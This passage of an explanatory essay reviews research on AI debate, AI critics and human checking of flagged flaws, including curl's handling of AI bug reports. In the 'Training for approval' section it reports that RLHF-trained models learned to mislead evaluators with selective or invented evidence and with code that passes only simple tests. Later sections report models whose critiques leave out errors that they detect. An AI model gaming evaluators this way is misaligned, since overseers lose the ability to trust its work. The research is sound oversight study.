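The two arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave selected judges up to five minutes. The judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with only the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

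Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with judges who could not read the story. The debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could read it and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges accepted the wrong answer in 40% of the cases where a single adviser argued for it. In about half of their mistakes with single advisers, judges had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive passage.

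*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges who couldn't read the story scored 60% without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate.

| Experiment | Judges' access to the story | What judges had in both conditions | What the researchers compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
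| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Quotations | Arguments or none | No clear effect |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to five minutes | Quotations | Arguments and replies, or none | 72% or 75% |
| Michael and colleagues | None | Genuine quotations and arguments | Two debaters or one adviser | 84% or 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | Genuine quotations and arguments | Two debaters or one adviser | 88% or 78% |

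The results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the relevant passages and can look at the story. The later experiments tested whether a second debater helps people who depend on what they are told, when a single adviser would mislead them half the time. The second debater can supply the passage that a dishonest adviser leaves out.

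Quotations seem to account for much of the benefit. When Khan and colleagues removed them, model judges became less accurate, since a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Model judges did best when they saw quotations without any arguments. The researchers expect useful forms of debate to need evidence of this kind, because a judge who can't see the story can't detect an invented version of it. A genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context, but the judge doesn't have to trust the debater who supplied it.

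### Persuasive advisers

Two newer studies measured more directly how people respond to true and false claims from AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged statements about COVID-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which cited sources. In some sessions one AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, and in others two advisers argued against each other.

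When a single adviser disagreed with a person, it was in effect claiming that the person's answer contained an error. People changed their answer 74.7% of the time when the adviser was right, and gave up a correct answer 50.7% of the time when it was wrong. These rates are close to s and f, the shares of true and false flags that a checker accepts. Here s is only about one and a half times f. Of the objections that people accepted, 47% were right, compared with 37% of all the objections they heard. Accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

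Knowing the accepted view didn't protect people from wrong advice. Those who generally agreed with the scientific consensus on COVID-19 gave up a correct answer 60.5% of the time when a single adviser wrongly disagreed, compared with 39.1% of the time for those who were sceptical of it. With two opposing advisers, accuracy across both groups rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas it ended at 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser.

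People can learn whom to trust if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently right model 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, a gap that Jones and colleagues don't treat as a real difference.

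These questions were hard to answer by reasoning alone, and the researchers had told participants not to look things up when they first answered. A programmer who can run a test gets immediate feedback on each flag, while someone reviewing a research plan may wait years for that feedback.

Feedback on past claims is also of limited use. After a model had been right throughout four conversations, it could still usually persuade people of a false claim in the fifth. If a critic is reliable only on flaws that people can easily test, its record on those will give people too much confidence in the other flaws it reports.

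### Training for approval

People's weaknesses as evaluators matter more when developers train a model on their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied critiques of critiques, tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual way to train a model on people's ratings.

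The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from one of two models that predicted human judgements, one based on ratings of arguments about stories and the other on preferences between chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the researchers first watched people evaluate code and found that these evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the language models for programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

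New evaluators judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question about a story and ten minutes for a program, which they could run.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
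| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance after training. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in that row, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs.

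The trained models used selective or invented evidence to defend wrong answers about stories. Their programs were harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed others. Evaluators could therefore miss errors even when they ran the code, since the training had rewarded programs for passing just the kind of simple test they used.

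The argument from Goodhart's law implies that a critic trained on approval would likewise learn to raise false flags that people accept. In the earlier invented example, the lenient checker had a precision of 82% when 60 of 100 flags were true. If training makes the false flags convincing enough that this checker accepts 50% of them instead of 30%, its precision drops to 73%, even though the critic raises no more false flags than before.

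Wen and colleagues did not test this, since their models wrote answers and programs and nobody judged a specific claimed flaw. A flag with a witness should be harder to fake than a whole program, because the checker has one input to try and knows what should happen. The time limits were also short and the models small, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. The closest evidence on advisers comes from Khan and colleagues, who selected arguments for persuasiveness. Model judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as pairs of opposing debaters became more persuasive.

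### Errors that neither side can locate

An opponent can only point out an error it can find. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, an argument has a false conclusion and therefore a faulty step, but neither the person making the argument nor the opponent can find that step. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated each other.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so the debater splits the claim into three: there is no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. The third is false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97, which anyone can find by division. For a number with hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that it isn't prime, but no known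 method can quickly find its factors. The opponent then knows that one of the smaller claims is false but can't say which.

A critic could support a false flag in the same way, with a 100-step argument that has one wrong step. The checker can test a few steps and will probably find nothing wrong. An opposing critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Most real arguments also have no equivalent of the quick test for primes, so the checker can't tell independently that the conclusion is false.

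This is harder to deal with than the n = 0 case, where a checker only had to follow three lines of code, because being more careful doesn't help if nobody involved can find the error.

### Opposing critics, probabilities and known flaws

The simplest response is to train a second critic to attack the first one's flags. The experiments with people suggest that this helps when the opponent can produce evidence the first side left out, but it isn't clear how much the exchange itself adds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge hears separate cases for both answers and neither adviser responds to the other. Hearing both sides gave most of the benefit. On hard questions, judges scored 65.7% with debate, 62.0% with double consultancy and 56.7% with a single adviser. On easy ones, they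 scored about 82% with either debate or double consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues likewise found that the critic's first message accounted for nearly all the gain and later replies rarely changed a verdict. Replies might still matter during training, when a debater could learn to avoid claims that an opponent would expose. Neither result shows what happens when the opponent can't locate the error.

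Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address that case by having the opponent estimate the probability that each step is correct, instead of identifying the faulty step. If one of 100 steps must be wrong and the opponent can't tell which, it can give each a probability of 99%. The first debater then has to show that one of these estimates is off. If the first debater can't locate the error either, it has no good way to choose which estimate to attack, so hiding the error is no longer an advantage. The result is theoretical and assumes, among other things, that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in the probabilities. No one has shown that people or current models can estimate probabilities well enough to use this method.

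Developers can also reward critics for finding independently established flaws, as OpenAI partly did by planting bugs for CriticGPT to find. Deciding how to reward a critic's other claims is harder, because giving no reward for them would leave it no reason to report new flaws, and penalising them all would teach it not to report new flaws.

The record of flaws also has to be right. Elasky and colleagues had language models review BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the models reported problems with the instructions or tests in 646 of them. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. A critic rewarded according to this test would learn to call the correct program wrong.

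## Flaws that nobody raises

If a checker looks only at what a critic flags, the share of flaws caught cannot exceed the share the critic raises, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

Suppose a large program contains 50 flaws and a critic flags 30 of them. A checker who accepts 90% of true flags catches 27. A perfect checker would catch 30, and the other 20 would stay in the program. To catch any of those, the checker has to search as well. Let c be the share of flaws that the critic flags, s the share of true flags that the checker accepts, and u the share of unflagged flaws that the checker finds without help. Then

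share of flaws caught = cs + (1 − c)u

A checker who finds 40% of the unflagged flaws catches 8 more flaws, for a total of 35. If having flags makes the checker search less carefully and find only 10% of the unflagged flaws, the total drops to 29. That loss of 6 flaws is twice what the checker could gain by accepting every true flag.

This limit is why training the checker did not help Nie and colleagues on the competition problems in Hard2Verify.

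### Twenty-nine developers, three kinds of review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* tested how flags affect people's own search. Twenty-nine developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, reviewed small programs with planted issues. They did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4 at the time), whose comments they could keep, edit or delete. In a third condition, they received a review that pointed out every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told participants it was generated automatically.

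Each condition had 24 reviews. The third row of the table subtracts the issues that reviewers kept from the total they reported.

| | No automated review | ChatGPT's review | Idealised review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (mean) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the reviewer added (mean) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
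| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted issues, yet the developers who started from them reported no more of these issues than those who started without a review. If they kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments, they found only about 14% of the planted issues it had missed. This figure is rough because it combines an average (42%) with a median (50%). One issue that ChatGPT missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

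The researchers conclude that the automated review kept people's attention on the places it mentioned. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT flagged the obvious issues and missed the hard ones, which people would have missed anyway. Comparing how often reviewers with and without the automated review found the issues it missed would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The locations of the comments partly support the researchers' view. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in every condition, but unaided reviewers differed more in which lines they chose. On one Java program, three unaided reviewers reported eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while reviewers with ChatGPT's help reported three such issues. Some of this difference arises because aided reviewers of the same program started from the same comments and kept most of them.

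People given the idealised review showed little sign of having stopped searching. Unaided reviewers raised 7.7 issues per review. Roughly two of these were planted, about half of the planted total, which leaves about 5.7 that nobody had planted. People given the idealised review added nearly as many, 5.6.

Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (must fix). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the additional issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. ChatGPT's help therefore led people to report more issues, but mostly minor ones. The two developers agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.32.

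Automated reviews did not save time. Reviewers took longer on average with either kind of review than without one, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even when every comment was correct, they still had to read the comments and check them against the code. Reviewers who had ChatGPT's help typically missed half of the planted issues, but they were no less confident than those who had the idealised review.

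The experiment had 24 reviews per condition, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. Current models would flag more of the issues. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find some types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

### What people and models notice

Later studies compare the flaws that people and models raise in the same work. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, 2026) collected 447 comments by human reviewers on 179 pull requests and had GPT-4 Turbo review the same files. The model recommended the same change as the human reviewer for 45 of the 447 comments (10%). For another 58, it flagged the same type of issue in the same place but proposed a different solution or was vague.

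The model also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had raised. The researchers examined 292 of these and considered 115 worth a developer's attention. One identified a bug in code that shortened two long lists of domain names. After shortening the second list, the code stored it in place of the first.

Newer models did even worse at raising people's concerns about agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) had three coding agents, running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, review changes to such files with access to the whole project. The agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns on the researchers' list. Missing or incorrect content made up about 25% of human reviewers' concerns and 5% of those from AI reviewers, who more often commented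 on how a file was organised. In one example of incorrect content, a file told agents to use a version of the Go programming language that did not yet exist. Running the project's tests won't show whether such an instruction is sensible.

The reference lists contain only what people raised, so these low percentages don't show that the models were worse reviewers overall. The researchers also didn't measure how many of the same concerns a second human reviewer would have raised. In the experiment with 29 developers, unaided developers often commented on different lines too. The agents may also have concentrated on other files, since 69% of the changes Yang and colleagues collected included such files.

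Human reviewers also miss some flaws. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One of them said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code where an AI reviewer found a potentially serious error.

### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A critic may fail to flag a flaw because it did not detect the flaw, or because it did not put what it detected into words. Saunders and colleagues, whose critiques helped labellers find flaws in summaries, devised a way to measure the second problem:

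1. A model writes two answers to the same question.
2. The model scores how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers select the answer with the lower score.
3. The model also writes a flag against each answer. A person judges whether each flag is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers select the answer with the less serious valid flag.
4. The researchers compare the quality of the answers selected by each method.

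Suppose the scores select the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs and the flags in only 60. Then the scores must reflect something about the answers that the flags didn't convey. A weaker critic can't explain the difference, because the same model, trained on all the tasks together, produced both.

The scores selected better answers than the flags did for summaries and 3-SAT puzzles, but worse ones for addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap for summaries was about the same for small and large models. Showing people eight flags per answer instead of one narrowed that gap but did not close it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques.

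The measurement can err in both directions. The flags have an advantage because a person checks them and can reject the model's bad guesses, which probably explains why the flags did better on some tasks. On the other hand, the model might score a summary correctly by recognising a writing style that often goes with poor summaries, and then it would have no specific flaw to state. People also judged the quality of the summaries, and they overlook flaws themselves.

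Tests of recent models use other methods. In the test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected some invalid proofs without giving an explanation that matched the experts'. It may have detected the errors but failed to describe them, or it may have rejected the proofs for the wrong reasons.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined how often reviewers who reject faulty code also name the flaw. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed code changes by AI agents, including 55 that were wrong but had passed a benchmark's usual tests. The models reviewed these 55 changes 495 times across three effort settings. They rejected the change in 205 reviews, and most of these rejections named the defect. The larger problem was that the other 290 reviews accepted the change, although a reviewer could mention a defect in its comments and still accept. Two of the three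 models also judged whether the reviews named the defect, and no person checked their judgements. For 32 of the 55 changes, it is also debatable whether the task required what the failing test checked.

Researchers can also look inside a model for information that its answers leave out. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small open models arithmetic problems in which an earlier step was sometimes wrong. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect the wrong steps. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but the models almost never expressed doubt in their answers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model used 30 as the number of days in a week and rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while a probe gave a strong error signal.

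These results don't show that the models found errors and left them unreported. Goel and colleagues did not ask them to look for errors, and the probe could not predict whether a wrong step would lead to a wrong final answer. The models may therefore not have used the information the probe detected. Such a probe also indicates only that something is wrong, so a person would still have to find the flaw.

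### Ways to find more of the flaws

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends that reviewers search the code themselves before they see an automated review. This should keep u, the share of unflagged flaws they find, close to their usual finding rate. In the opening example, the checker would then catch 35 flaws instead of 29. The researchers did not test this, and they acknowledge that it would not save time. A fair test would give all reviewers the same flags and the same total time, but show the flags to half of them before their own search and to the other half after it.

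Another option is to assign people or models to the parts that nobody has flagged. Reviewers in the *First Come First Served* experiment were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first, so a team could have each reviewer start with a different unflagged file, though this too is untested. With AI reviewers, the team can check a log to see what they have read. In one setting of *CyberDual* (2026), a study of AI reviewers facing AI attackers, the reviewers had not seen any of the planted lines in more than a third of the attacks they missed.

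Nie and colleagues provide some direct evidence on models. Their method rejected more invalid solutions when its critic searched halves and quarters of a solution as well as the whole. Searching parts smaller than quarters added little. Some of the improvement may come just from searching more often.

Assigning people to review unflagged parts takes human attention, which may be getting scarcer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers of open-source AI projects are making fewer comments per thousand lines of code.

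Several critics find more flaws than one only if they miss different flaws. Two critics that each flag 30 of 50 flaws together flag 42 on average if their misses are independent, but only 30 if they flag the same ones. In *CyberDual*, three AI reviewers mostly missed different attacks in one setting, while reviewers from the Claude family shared blind spots in another.

Running the same kind of review again may also help, but the evidence is weak. In Kwon (2026), *We Fixed the Scorer First*, two review passes found planted defects in 22 of 24 trials, and one pass found them in 14. The trials were repeats of only eight cases, and after correcting for this the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

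The overlap between critics can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain. If two critics search independently and each finds 30 flaws, 18 of them in common, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. They have found 42 of these, so about 8 remain. This estimate is too low when critics tend to miss the same flaws. If there were really 50 flaws and the critics had 25 in common, the same calculation would give a total of 36. They would have found 35, so only one would seem to remain when there were actually 15.

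## The cost of checking many flags

Adding critics can uncover more flaws, but it also produces more flags (claimed flaws) to check. Even if checking one flag takes much less time than finding one flaw, checking all the flags can take longer than searching for flaws would have.

Suppose a reviewer searches a program for 10 hours and finds 10 flaws, an average of 60 minutes each. A critic then raises 200 flags, 20 of them correct, and each flag takes 10 minutes to check. One check takes a sixth of the time needed to find a flaw, but checking all 200 flags takes more than 33 hours, or 100 minutes for each of the 20 confirmed flaws.

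More generally, let π be the share of flags that are true, a the minutes it takes to confirm a true flag, and b the minutes it takes to reject a false one. If the checker makes no mistakes,

minutes per confirmed flaw = a + b(1 − π)/π

where (1 − π)/π is the number of false flags for each true one. The table compares a checker who needs 10 minutes for any flag with one who needs 5 minutes for a true flag and 15 for a false one.

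| Share of flags that are true | Minutes per confirmed flaw, all flags take 10 | Minutes per confirmed flaw, true flags take 5 and false ones 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 50 | 65 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 |
| 5% | 200 | 290 |

The first checker confirms a flaw in less time than the 60-minute search only if more than about 17% of the flags are true. For the second checker, the threshold is 21%. But searching usually gets slower once the reviewer has found the easy flaws. If the next ten flaws would take three hours each to find, checking would be faster even at 100 minutes per confirmed flaw.

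### Reports to curl

Volunteers maintain curl, the data transfer tool that stopped paying for bug reports. In September 2025, project leader Daniel Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl was receiving three or four security reports a week. Assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several members of the seven-person security team.

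In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports to curl had described real vulnerabilities. From 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to Stenberg, who added that some of the worthless reports took a long time to debunk. The team thus had to assess more than 20 reports for each real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. At the end of January 2026, curl announced the end of its rewards. It also moved security reports to another platform, but returned to the old one on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

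The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that by April 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and that junk reports were no longer a problem. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards and how much from better AI models.

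As reports improved, the curl team spent less effort assessing them per confirmed vulnerability, but its total workload grew because there were so many more reports. In May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Three or four reports a week with under 5% confirmed means at most one real vulnerability every five or six weeks. Seven a week with 15% confirmed means about one every week, and each one also needs a fix and a published advisory.

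The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In October they decided to handle less serious ones in public so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and describes the key maintainers as strained and overloaded.

### Forty-five claims in one email

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for security flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

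| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last claim had the problem backwards, and the proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

Only 11% of the claimed vulnerabilities were real vulnerabilities, but 91% were real bugs. The 11% depends on curl's standards, which the team had recently raised. The reports came with reproducers, short tests that trigger the problem. A reproducer can prove that a bug exists, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit it in realistic use. Stenberg also complains that AI reports are far too long, which adds to the time each one takes to check.

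Flags can be worth reading even when few of them are true. In September the same scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. That report included a full reproducer, and the team confirmed it within hours, according to Stenberg. Minutes per confirmed flaw is an incomplete measure because it gives this vulnerability the same weight as a trivial one.

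The critic can also do more of the checking before sending a report. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed and published. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) calls the findings accurate and partly credits the skilled people behind them.

### Unfixed reports and false reports

In March 2026 HackerOne, which runs a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, paused submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that paid people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software. Agarwal attributes the pause to more reports than people could assess. HackerOne (2026) instead attributes it to AI-assisted research finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. The programme paid only for vulnerabilities that a project had confirmed, fixed and disclosed, so false reports didn't qualify. The pause is better evidence of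 a shortage of people to fix flaws than of too many false reports.

False reports remain a problem elsewhere. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting vulnerability reports for its open-source products because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

A report can be true even if it hasn't led to a fix. Maintainers may not have read it yet, or may have confirmed the flaw but not had time to fix it. At curl, 11 of the scanner's reported bugs were still waiting for a fix almost two weeks after the email. Counting only the flaws that maintainers have fixed would understate how many of a critic's flags are true.

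### From ten minutes to three

One way to reduce the total checking time is to make each check faster. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines warnings from a static-analysis tool at the Chinese technology company Tencent. A developer checks each warning, and a second person checks the ones the developer considers false. In interviews, five employees estimated that each check takes about 10 minutes, so a real bug takes about 10 minutes and a false alarm about 20.

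The researchers collected 433 warnings, of which 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. By the formula above, Tencent spent 10 + 20 × 328/105, or about 72 minutes, for each real bug. The true time is probably higher, because Du and colleagues had excluded many false alarms for which the surrounding code was unavailable. With those included, more than 90% of the warnings were false. At 90%, each real bug takes 190 minutes.

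They report that explanations written by a language model cut the average time to validate a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. If that applied to both checks, the checking time per real bug in the collected warnings would fall from 72 minutes to 22. But they give no figures for how accurately people judged the warnings with explanations, and don't describe how they measured the time. They add that even partly inaccurate explanations helped people identify issues faster.

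Without accuracy figures, it is impossible to tell whether people checked the warnings more efficiently or just trusted the explanations. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations also saved time, but people often accepted incorrect explanations. Measuring minutes per confirmed bug would not reveal this problem. If Tencent's reviewers took 3 minutes per check but dismissed a third of the real bugs, they would still spend only about 34 minutes per confirmed bug.

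### Filtering flags with another model

A second model can discard flags before anyone reads them. The best filter that Du and colleagues tested combines a language model with conventional program analysis. For a warning that a program could divide by zero on line 80, for example, the filter collects the conditions that must hold for the program to reach that line with a zero divisor, and the model works out whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the filter discards the warning.

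The filter removed 94–98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, but it also removed real bugs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| Model in the filter | Warnings left to check | Real bugs among them | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 433 | 105 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 112 | 92 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 106 | 90 | 15 |
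| Qwen-3-Coder | 90 | 83 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 79 | 26 |

At the same checking times as before, people would need about 127 hours to check all the warnings and 22 hours to check those left after filtering with Claude Opus 4. The filter would save 105 hours but lose 13 real bugs, or about eight hours saved per lost bug. Switching to GPT-4o would save another six and a half hours but lose 13 more bugs, or half an hour per bug. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed bug does.

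Newer models may lose fewer bugs. Du and colleagues note that companies expect to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and this filter kept fewer than that with all four models. They suggest using it to replace one of the two human checks.

Nie and colleagues give a formula for the work that remains after filtering. Their filter rejects some solutions to a problem, and experts review the rest:

reviews per valid solution kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

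Here p is the share of all solutions that are valid. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid solutions that it wrongly rejects. The 1 stands for the review of the valid solution itself, and the fraction is the number of invalid solutions that experts must review for each valid one. The result is the inverse of precision, where precision is the share of solutions reaching the experts that are valid. The same formula works for flags.

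Suppose 5% of solutions are valid. Without a filter, experts review 20 solutions for each valid one. In the test on research-level problems, voting on whole solutions rejected 35.9% of the invalid ones and checking proposed errors separately rejected 58.0%, while each method wrongly rejected at most 5% of the valid ones. If each method wrongly rejected the full 5% of valid solutions, experts would review about 13.8 solutions per valid one after voting and 9.4 after separate checking.

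The saving would be different in the test itself, where 35 of the 94 solutions (37%) were valid, rather than 5%. If only 1% were valid and the error rates stayed the same, experts would still have to review about 45 solutions per valid one after separate checking, compared with about 68 after voting.

The formula counts only valid solutions that survive the filter, so it doesn't account for the loss of those the filter rejects. Nie and colleagues also tested separate checking with the filter required to keep every valid solution in the test. It then rejected 50.4% of the invalid ones. If 5% of solutions are valid, that means 10.4 reviews per valid solution, only one more than before. This is encouraging, but the 50.4% is very uncertain, and a filter that keeps all 35 valid solutions in a test may still reject some later.

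People who use a filter need to know what it discards, which they can't learn by checking only the flags that pass. In Agarwal's search for software defects, AI reviewers discarded about 135 of 171 candidates. One candidate they unanimously rejected, an overflow in the image library lcms2, proved to be a real vulnerability when another agent re-examined it. Reviewers had also unanimously endorsed an OpenSSL vulnerability that did not exist, so agreement among models is not a safe reason to skip human checks, whether the models accept or reject a flag.

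Checking a random sample of the discarded flags would help estimate how many were real. If someone checked 30 of Agarwal's 135 discarded candidates and found no real defects, up to about 10% of the 135 could still plausibly be real. Checking those 30 would take five hours at 10 minutes each, but it could take weeks if each took hours or days, as some reports do for curl's maintainers.
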